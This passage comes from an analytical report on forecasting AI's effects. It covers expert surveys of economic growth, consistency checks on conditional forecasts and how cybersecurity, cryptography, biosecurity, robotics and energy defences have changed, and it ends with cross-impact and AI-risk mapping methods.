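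| Group | People | Average chance of rapid scenario | Annual growth, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid | Annual growth, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

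The growth figures are medians for American GDP. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid.

Modest growth before 2030 is easy to reconcile with the rapid scenario, since AI might reach those abilities only at the end of the period. One economist wrote about the years to 2030 that "Power plants and robots need to be built first." The forecasts for 2045–49 are harder to explain, because the economy would by then have had 15 years to use cheap robots and automated science, yet economists expected growth to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. Their most common reason was slow adoption, and they often compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

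That argument is good for a deployment lag of several years but weaker for the late 2040s, when robots could be building both. Karger and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that participants relied too much on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. If so, many participants accepted new robots and laboratories for the sake of the question but still expected the economy to respond much as it had before, which would make their forecasts too low.

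The survey also covered electricity as an input to AI. AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024, and the median economist expected it to use 4% in 2030, or 7.4% if AI progress is rapid. Another question described a policy in which the government spends 0.4% of GDP a year on AI and speeds up permits for data centres, chip factories and related power supplies. The median economist thought this would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, but only 0.2 if AI was already progressing rapidly. One economist thought most of the benefit would come from looser restrictions on energy and similar things, not from the subsidies.

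### What the scenarios leave joined together

The rapid scenario combines software, robots and automated research, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Growth of 3.5% might depend mostly on the robots or hardly at all. Participants' explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenario usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, so they were answering a somewhat different question from those who took the description literally. A scenario with rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics would show how much growth depends on the robots.

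Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed much more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. They split the variance in forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, by source. For growth up to 2030, 16% of the variance came from economists forecasting different growth under the same scenario for AI progress, and 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

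If this is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities would settle little of the dispute, and economists would learn more by studying how quickly firms adopt technology and what else firms need. But the calculation probably overstates the contrast, because it combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which is more likely. It also counted different ideas about the robots in a scenario as disagreement about the economy.

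The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, included a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. It used the same combined scenarios, so it doesn't separate the technologies either. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. Yet both groups had a median growth forecast of 2.5% up to 2030. The panel included different people, so the higher chance of rapid progress might not mean anyone had changed their mind.

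### Whether the answers fit together

A person's unconditional forecast should equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. Group medians don't have to match this average exactly, but a large gap suggests the forecasts may be inconsistent. For growth in 2045–49, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighted by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios, these come to 2.6%, close to their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. For AI company staff and policy researchers, the same calculation gives 3.7%, well above their unconditional forecast of 3.0%. As a group, they may not have fully included their expectations about AI in their overall forecast.

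Many members of the public broke an even simpler rule, that an unconditional forecast must lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones, since one of the three scenarios must happen. For growth up to 2030, 106 of the 401 members of the public gave an unconditional forecast outside that range, and the researchers dropped their answers to that question. They dropped answers from far fewer experts, partly because they had asked the experts, but not the public, to review inconsistent answers. Correcting and dropping answers barely changed the medians.

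Passing these checks is only weak evidence of consistency. The researchers also compared each unconditional forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, but queried it only if the two differed by more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who predicted 2.5% growth could have given scenario forecasts that averaged 14% without being queried.

The epidemic forecasts can be checked in a similar way. If the risk is 1.5% when AI matches the virologists and 0.3% overall, the chance of AI matching them by early 2026 can be at most 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% accounts for all of the 0.3%. The first panel's forecasts were well within this limit, since most of its members expected AI to take until after 2030. The figures Parry and colleagues report are less consistent. After the trial, the median forecast of an epidemic was 0.2%, but it was 0.3% assuming that only 5% of participants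 succeeded in a repeat. Better results in the repeat would raise the forecast, so the overall figure should be at least 0.3%. The mismatch is small and may come from comparing medians of slightly different groups.

### Choosing which conditions to ask about

There are too many technologies to ask experts about every combination, so researchers need to choose which ones to ask about. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called "conditional trees". Experts break a distant question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, into nearer events and estimate how each would change the answer. The institute describes the trees as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others.

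A question is more useful if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. Suppose the forecast risk of a catastrophe is 2%, and there is a 50% chance that laboratories will automate. Learning whether they will would move the forecast to 3% or 1%, an average change of one percentage point. A dramatic event with a 1% chance might raise the forecast to 20%, but the forecast would barely fall if the event didn't happen. The average change is only about 0.4 points, so the question about laboratories is more useful.

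The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters. Its questions included whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would double every two years until 2030, and whether, before 2050, anyone would shut down an AI system for seeking power. These two questions are only about AI and people's responses to it, but the same method could show which advances in biology, robotics or energy matter most to an AI forecast.

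### Counting one catastrophe twice

Forecasters who treat each danger separately may count the same event more than once. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes, with separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares their answers for the three risks. Both groups considered biology the least likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. An engineered disease that an AI helped design could belong under both biology and AI, and a nuclear war that an AI started could belong under both nuclear weapons and AI.

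Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, AI causes a catastrophe in five, a disease in four and nuclear weapons in four. In two of the futures an AI designs the disease, and in another an AI starts the nuclear war. Adding the three risks gives 13%, but only ten of the futures contain a catastrophe. The correct total subtracts the overlap:

5% + 4% + 4% − 3% = 10%.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. If biology forecasters and AI forecasters each leave AI-designed diseases to the other group, nobody counts futures with those diseases. If the same happens with the nuclear war, the total falls to 7%.

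Adding the chances of separate risks overstates the total only slightly when the risks seldom occur together. The institute's summary, for example, adds the forecasts for attacks with biological weapons by states and by other groups. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the sum would overstate the chance of at least one attack by only 0.01 percentage points. The risks from AI and biology may overlap much more, because experts in the first epidemic survey expected AI to make epidemics more likely. A survey can avoid both mistakes by asking for the chance of any catastrophe, and then for the share of that chance that would involve more than one technology.

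### Which forecasts anyone can score

Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition happens. The condition about the virologists' test happened, so the 1.5% forecast for 2028 can be scored by early 2029. But a year without an epidemic would be very weak evidence, because the chance of one is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. Even a century without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by only about three to one, if the risk stayed constant. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by five to one.

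The forecasts about the virologists' test and the laboratory trial already have clear results, but neither result shows whether the forecasters understood how AI's abilities affect the risk of an epidemic.

The Chicago Fed survey asked about some short-term outcomes, such as unemployment and inflation in March 2026, which anyone can now check. Researchers can check its forecasts of growth during 2026 and the leading AI company's revenue in early 2027. These questions were unconditional, but to score the forecasts for the three scenarios, researchers must wait until the end of 2030 and then decide which scenario happened. That will be difficult if software has reached the rapid scenario while robots are still in the slow one. The questions from the conditional trees study may take longer still, as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version on a forecasting website, has an end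 date of 2100.

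## What has happened to defences, biology, robotics and energy so far

It is too early to check forecasts for 2030, but the past few years show how other technologies have changed while AI improved. Assuming that another technology stays fixed is safest when AI improves much faster than it does, or when it takes a long time to deploy. In 2026, software security provided the clearest evidence on both conditions.

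### The pace of AI

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Progress on vaguer work, where success is harder to judge, may have sped up less.

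If AI's pace doubles, twice as much AI progress happens during any delay in another technology. A power line that takes six years to build would be finished after the equivalent of twelve years of AI progress at the old pace. The gap in speed between AI and other technologies can therefore widen even if none of the others slows down.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution is growing while other sources of progress weaken. Anthropic allowed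 for this possibility when it changed its threshold for accelerated research in July. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Forecasters should consider both a steady pace and a doubled one.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and released it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, giving defenders a head start. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing*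 (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then, defenders had had such a model to themselves for nine weeks, less than the 90 days the software industry normally allows before publishing details of a flaw. The safeguards extend this head start as long as they work and no rival releases a similar model without them.

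How far ahead Mythos Preview was depends on the skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

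The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also started spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Crediting the whole increase to Mythos Preview would mean wrongly holding spending fixed. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

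Whatever the cause, people could not deal with flaws as fast as they were found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also publishes a running count for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures in the table are quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

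| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Far more reports could follow, because Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

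These rates are rough. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from the November totals. More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it. But even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have been open more than five months later.

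In May Anthropic reported a much shorter time, with maintainers taking two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. But they had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slow ones, especially as the programme was only a few weeks old. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Delaying reports is also risky, because other people may find the same flaw in the meantime. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 cases in which maintainers had repaired a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

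Repairs went much faster where companies were fixing their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the open-source rate. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also didn't have to report them to anyone else or wait for a volunteer to repair them.

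### From repair to installation

A software fix protects users only after they install it. The telecommunications company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the American government lists because attackers are known to use them. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 43 days presumably cover only the flaws that were fully fixed. Most never were, so the typical flaw probably stays open for longer.

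In 2025, before Mythos Preview, organisations proactively fixed 30% more instances of flaws than in 2024, according to Security Point Break (2026), a security blog. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for usable flaws, used in an earlier section, assumes that a defender repairs every flaw it finds. It gives a different answer if *D* counts only the repairs that users have installed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and AI lets the attacker and the defender each find 80 of them at random.

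| Share of the defender's discoveries repaired and installed | Flaws the attacker can still use |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80 |
| One eighth | 72 |
| Half | 48 |
| All | 16 |

A forecaster who held defences fixed would predict 80 usable flaws, while one who assumed every discovered flaw would be repaired would predict 16. Open-source maintainers have repaired only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them, so the first forecast is much closer to the truth for now, even though defenders' tools have improved greatly.

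Defenders can shorten the lag when a few organisations control most of the installations. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, describes flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers noticed the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team used AI to work out how to exploit them. The maintainers had treated attackers' abilities as fixed, and so underestimated the danger.

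PHP's maintainers and the security team then spent months getting patches to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. The wave of attacks many people expected did not come. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, so the flaws had not stayed entirely secret. Many smaller servers remained unpatched afterwards. Forecasts should assume that defences respond within months at the big hosts and much more slowly at the smaller ones.

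### Proving that software is safe

Programmers can use formal verification to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of finding flaws one at a time. A computer checks every step of a mathematical proof about the program. This method used to be too slow for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the proofs' length as a billion lines. By October 2026, formal verification, a defensive technology, had changed greatly, though a forecaster a few years earlier could reasonably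 have held it fixed.

The proofs for the 123 libraries are limited in scope. They concern 239 test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude proved that these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to versions built for RISC-V, a chip design that few servers or phones use, and rely on a simplified model of the computer. They don't rule out other mistakes, such as showing one customer's data to another.

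Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but even a perfect proof won't reveal a requirement missing from the specification. Buterin expected flaws to survive where human intentions are hard to specify, and the evidence so far supports him.

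Verification could eventually make some repairs unnecessary, because a company that proves each new version of its software free of memory errors before release has none to repair afterwards. That would help new software first. Old software in factories, hospitals and cars would keep its flaws until someone replaced it, which can take ten years or more.

### Cryptography before and after deployment

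In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic's account, says the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The weakness effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut that work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

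HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so nobody had to replace it, and the discovery prevented harm.

Replacing cryptography that people already use takes far longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards for them eight years later, in August 2024. Its draft plan would retire the older methods by 2035, which leaves eleven years to install the replacements.

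The pace varies a lot within that period. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys. A few browser makers and web companies had made this change through automatic updates. Websites had barely begun to replace the certificates that prove their identity, because that requires browsers, certificate issuers and millions of site owners to change together. Devices with cryptography built into their chips may never switch to quantum-resistant methods.

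AI progress could also weaken the replacement standards. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the main attack in these results does not break those standards. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the replacement standards. In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026), NIST agreed that its standards remained sound.

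A forecaster can therefore hold most deployed cryptography fixed for a year or two, but not the methods for attacking it. If HAWK had become a standard and manufacturers had built it into cars and payment terminals, the same $100,000 discovery could have led to years of replacement work. Replacing encryption late also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied, because the copies can be decrypted once an attack on the old encryption becomes practical.

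### Biological defences

Most large companies that make DNA to order already screen it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, agree to check both customers and orders. The group has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. An attacker might still avoid screening by looking for a supplier that doesn't do it, so the benefit of screening depends heavily on the remaining fifth of the market, which voluntary rules are least likely to reach.

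Screening can also fail where it exists. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders containing disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. But screening software can improve quickly. When Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed proteins could get past it, several developers updated their tools. The researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. American rules have changed more slowly. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised screening policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

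The technology to detect new diseases also exists but is not widely used. The American national programme for testing waste water began in 2020 and within five years had well over 1,000 sites, serving roughly 40% of the population. Most sites test for particular diseases, such as Covid and influenza. Finding a disease that nobody has seen before requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, and by 2025 only a few dozen American sites did this regularly.

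Air monitoring has changed even less. In 2003 the American government started BioWatch, which samples the air in more than 30 cities for a short list of known biological agents. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories, so results take up to 36 hours. A forecaster who assumed in 2003 that BioWatch would stay the same would have been right for almost two decades. The government cancelled one replacement in 2014, and its auditors reported in 2021 that the next one faced technical problems too.

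The technology for clean indoor air already exists. In 2023 ASHRAE, a society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a room needs to limit the spread of infection. The standard is voluntary, and there is no national count of the buildings that meet it. American auditors estimated in 2020 that 41% of school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Refitting them all would mean completing about 5,400 a day to finish in three years, or about 1,600 a day to finish in ten.

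A vaccine can be developed and approved in less than a year. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 10 January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 66 days later. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine 327 days after the sequence appeared. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to reduce that to 100 days. Designing the vaccine took only days, so most of any time saved must come from faster testing and manufacturing.

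Delivering the vaccines took longer still. A year after vaccinations began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A forecast made in 2019 that held vaccines fixed for three years would have been badly wrong for rich countries, but less wrong for poor ones.

Defences can also get worse. In August 2025 the American health department ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million in total, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had been developed fastest against Covid. Assuming that defences will stay at today's level is usually pessimistic, but it becomes optimistic when governments stop funding them.

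### Robots in work

About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Factories installed 542,000 that year, about as many as in each of the previous three years, even though AI improved greatly over that period. Most of these robots repeat one task in a fixed place, so better AI does little for them until factories redesign the work.

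Shipments of general-purpose robots are growing from a tiny base. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and other estimates were somewhat higher. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows rather than ordinary workplaces. One of the better-documented trials took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots made by the company Figure spent about 11 months on a single task, loading metal parts. Figure says they contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars.

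In *AI 2027*, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The 2025 figure is about 1,100 a month, so production would have to grow roughly 900-fold in three years, doubling in less than four months each time. If annual shipments instead grew fivefold every year, they would reach about 1.6 million in 2028, or 135,000 a month. Even at this slower rate, today's number of robots would be a poor guide to the number in three years, though robots would still be rare compared with the world's several billion workers.

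### Power plants and data centres

The time needed to supply AI with electricity depends on which part of the system is missing. According to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report on AI, a company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but a new power line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Developers of American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The wait had been less than two years in 2008, so connecting to the grid became slower while AI progress sped up.

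Nuclear power is even slower. Construction began on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, and they entered commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. A forecaster can safely assume that a reactor nobody has started building will supply no electricity within three years.

Companies can sometimes avoid the slow step. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers, because the grid could not supply enough power. A forecaster who assumed that the grid would hardly change would have been right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the data centre could not open. The supply of turbines is also limited, since manufacturers of large gas turbines had filled much of their capacity for the rest of the decade by late 2025.

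Energy can change a lot in ten years. Solar capacity worldwide grew about tenfold between 2014 and 2024, although few parts of the power system changed quickly. Solar panels spread fast because factories make them in huge numbers and builders can install them in months.

### One, three and ten years

The ratings in the table are judgements about whether a forecaster can treat each technology as fixed. They cover what people have installed, except where noted, and assume that each technology keeps changing at roughly its recent pace.

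| Field | One year | Three years | Ten years | Usual effect of holding it fixed too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for finding and exploiting software flaws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Understates danger if attackers get the tools first, overstates it if defenders do |
| Defences of large software companies | Poor | Poor | Poor | Overstates danger |
| Software on old or neglected machines | Fair | Doubtful | Poor | Overstates danger |
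| Deployed cryptography | Fair, except for automatic updates | Doubtful | Poor | Overstates danger |
| DNA-order screening | Fair for coverage, poor for the software | Doubtful | Poor | Overstates danger, unless rules weaken |
| Disease monitoring | Fair | Doubtful | Doubtful | Overstates danger |
| Indoor air cleaning | Fair | Fair | Doubtful | Overstates danger |
| Vaccines | Fair without an emergency, poor in one | Poor in an emergency | Poor | Overstates danger |
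| General-purpose robots | Fair for the whole economy | Doubtful | Poor | Understates both benefits and dangers |
| Data centres | Doubtful | Poor | Poor | Understates AI's growth |
| Power lines and nuclear plants | Fair | Fair, apart from projects already under way | Poor | Understates AI's growth |

Some of the "fair" ratings for one year depend on how many people have to act. A browser company can update a billion devices in weeks, but millions of building owners have to buy their own air filters. If AI invented a better filter, those owners would still have to buy it. A government could change this by requiring clean air in public buildings, but the construction would take years, so a forecaster would have time to notice.

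The three-year ratings are the most sensitive to faster AI. If AI begins to write, test and install most software repairs, even neglected machines could change within three years, provided their owners allow it. Until robots can do much of the building, faster AI would speed up new power lines less, because permits and construction take most of the time. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up should therefore shorten the period over which they assume software stays fixed by more than the period for buildings and grids.

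Disease monitoring and air cleaning are only "doubtful" over ten years because their past progress has been uneven. Waste-water testing spread to hundreds of cities within a few years once Covid created demand for it, while BioWatch hardly changed in almost twenty years. The technology was available in both cases, so forecasting these defences over ten years largely means forecasting whether governments will pay for them.

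## Methods for forecasting several technologies together

Ratings like these treat each technology separately, but a forecast of AI's effects has to combine them. Forecasters have been developing methods for this since the 1960s. Each method lets some technologies change together but holds others fixed.

### Cross-impact analysis

In the mid-1960s the American forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed a promotional game called *Future* for Kaiser, an aluminium company. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of the others. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play through a set of events many times, and cross-impact analysis developed from that program.

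*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how to run a cross-impact analysis. The forecaster lists the events, usually between 10 and 40, gives each a probability, and estimates how each would change the probabilities of the others. A computer then picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It repeats this until it has decided every event, which completes one run. After many runs, each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

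The adjustments usually apply to odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Working with odds keeps probabilities below 100%. Quadrupling a 30% chance would give an impossible 120%, but quadrupling its odds gives a 63% chance.

In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance of happening in the next five years if neither capable AI nor good detection arrives. Capable AI multiplies the odds of an attack by 4, which raises the chance to 17.4%. Good detection divides the odds by 4, which lowers the chance to 1.3%. If both arrive, their effects cancel out and the chance is 5%. Capable AI and good detection each have a 50% chance of arriving. The last three columns show how often each case occurs under different assumptions about detection.

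| Case | Chance of attack | Detection never arrives | Detection arrives independently of AI | AI makes detection likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| AI only | 17.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Detection only | 1.3% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | | 11.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

In the last column, detection has an 80% chance of arriving if AI does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance is still 50%, so the fall from 7.2% to 5.9% comes entirely from the two technologies tending to arrive together. If AI instead made detection less likely, perhaps because AI companies hired the engineers who would have built it, and the 80% and 20% were swapped, the chance of an attack would be 8.5%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how the arrival of one technology affects the chance of the other, as well as how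 likely each is overall.

Accounting for the link between AI and detection changes the estimate of AI's own effect even more. If detection never arrives, AI adds 12.4 percentage points to the chance of an attack. If AI makes detection more likely, the chance is 7.5% in futures with AI and 4.3% in futures without it, a difference of 3.2 points.

With three events, a forecaster can add up the cases by hand. Forty events have more than a trillion combinations, which is why Gordon used simulation. A simulation needs many runs to be precise. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of the 5.9% probability would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points.

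The random order of events can also distort the result. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, experts put the chance of declining returns from conventional research at 20%, or 5% if much chemical research moved to computers. When Gordon made the move to computers certain, the simulation gave a 13% chance of declining returns, about halfway between the two. This is probably because, in half the runs, the program determined whether returns declined before it reached the move to computers. In the attack example, a random order would give 6.4% instead of 7.2% when the technologies are independent. Determining causes before their effects avoids this problem.

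Forecasters can also mistakenly count the same influence twice. An expert who says 5% may already have allowed for the chance that AI and detection will arrive, as people often do in conditional surveys. The chance of an attack with neither technology would then be about 3.4%, and a forecaster who started from 5% would overestimate the chance of an attack. Gordon describes both ways of asking the question, so the forecaster needs to tell the experts which version to answer.

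In 1974 the French firm SEMA used the method to study events that could affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990. But the method holds fixed every technology that is not on the list, and it considers events only in pairs. It therefore cannot represent a case in which AI helps attackers much more once laboratories have automated, unless the forecaster adds that combination as a separate event. Longer lists quickly become impractical, since ten events require 90 judgements and forty require 1,560. Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before they finish. No one has proved that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

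### Checking whether a scenario fits together

Critics of cross-impact analysis objected that rough expert opinions can't support such precise calculations. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains a method from 2001 in which experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3, instead of estimating probabilities. A scenario consists of one state for every factor. For each possible state of a factor, the forecaster adds up the scores it receives from the states chosen for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one.

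Suppose fast AI scores +2 for common attacks and −2 for rare ones, while strong detection scores −3 for common attacks and +3 for rare ones. Together they give common attacks a total of −1 and rare attacks +1, so a scenario that combines them with common attacks is inconsistent. If fast AI also strongly promotes detection, and nothing else affects detection, any scenario with fast AI and weak detection is inconsistent too, including the one a forecaster gets by letting AI improve while holding detection fixed at weak.

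The test can rule out nearly all combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's illustration, five people influence each other's opinions of a statement, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly, a link that would be hard to spot by looking at pairs of people.

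An inconsistent scenario can still happen. In the attack example where AI makes detection more likely, AI arrives without detection in only 10% of futures, but those futures account for 30% of the risk of an attack. A forecaster who kept only the best-fitting combinations would discard the most dangerous one. The method is therefore better for finding coherent plans than for estimating risks.

Researchers have used this method for energy policy and for scenarios of global carbon emissions. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies it to the years 2025 to 2050, using AI to simulate the expert panels. The paper also adds random shocks to test whether consistent scenarios persist when events differ from what the panels described. Simulated panels save time, but if one AI model plays every expert, their agreement is weak evidence.

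The standard method keeps the list of factors and the strength of every influence constant. Under this method, fast AI would promote detection equally strongly in 2025 and 2050, even if AI had become much better at designing sensors by 2050.

### Maps of AI risk

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to map the whole argument about AI risk. It extended a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 to show where experts on catastrophic AI risk disagreed. Each box in the map represents a disputed hypothesis or a group of them. Arrows connect inputs, such as progress in computing hardware and brain science and competition between AI developers, to intermediate questions, such as how suddenly AI will improve, and then to different kinds of catastrophe. The team planned to collect experts' probabilities for the boxes and calculate the chance of each outcome,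 but most of its early work went into the map itself.

An arrow in this diagram means only that learning about one box would change the probability of another, though people often call such diagrams causal maps. A government that changed the first box could not assume that the second would change too. The arrows also can't form a loop, so if AI improves chips and better chips improve AI, the diagram needs separate boxes for each stage. This is a serious limitation for studying couplings, because many run in both directions.

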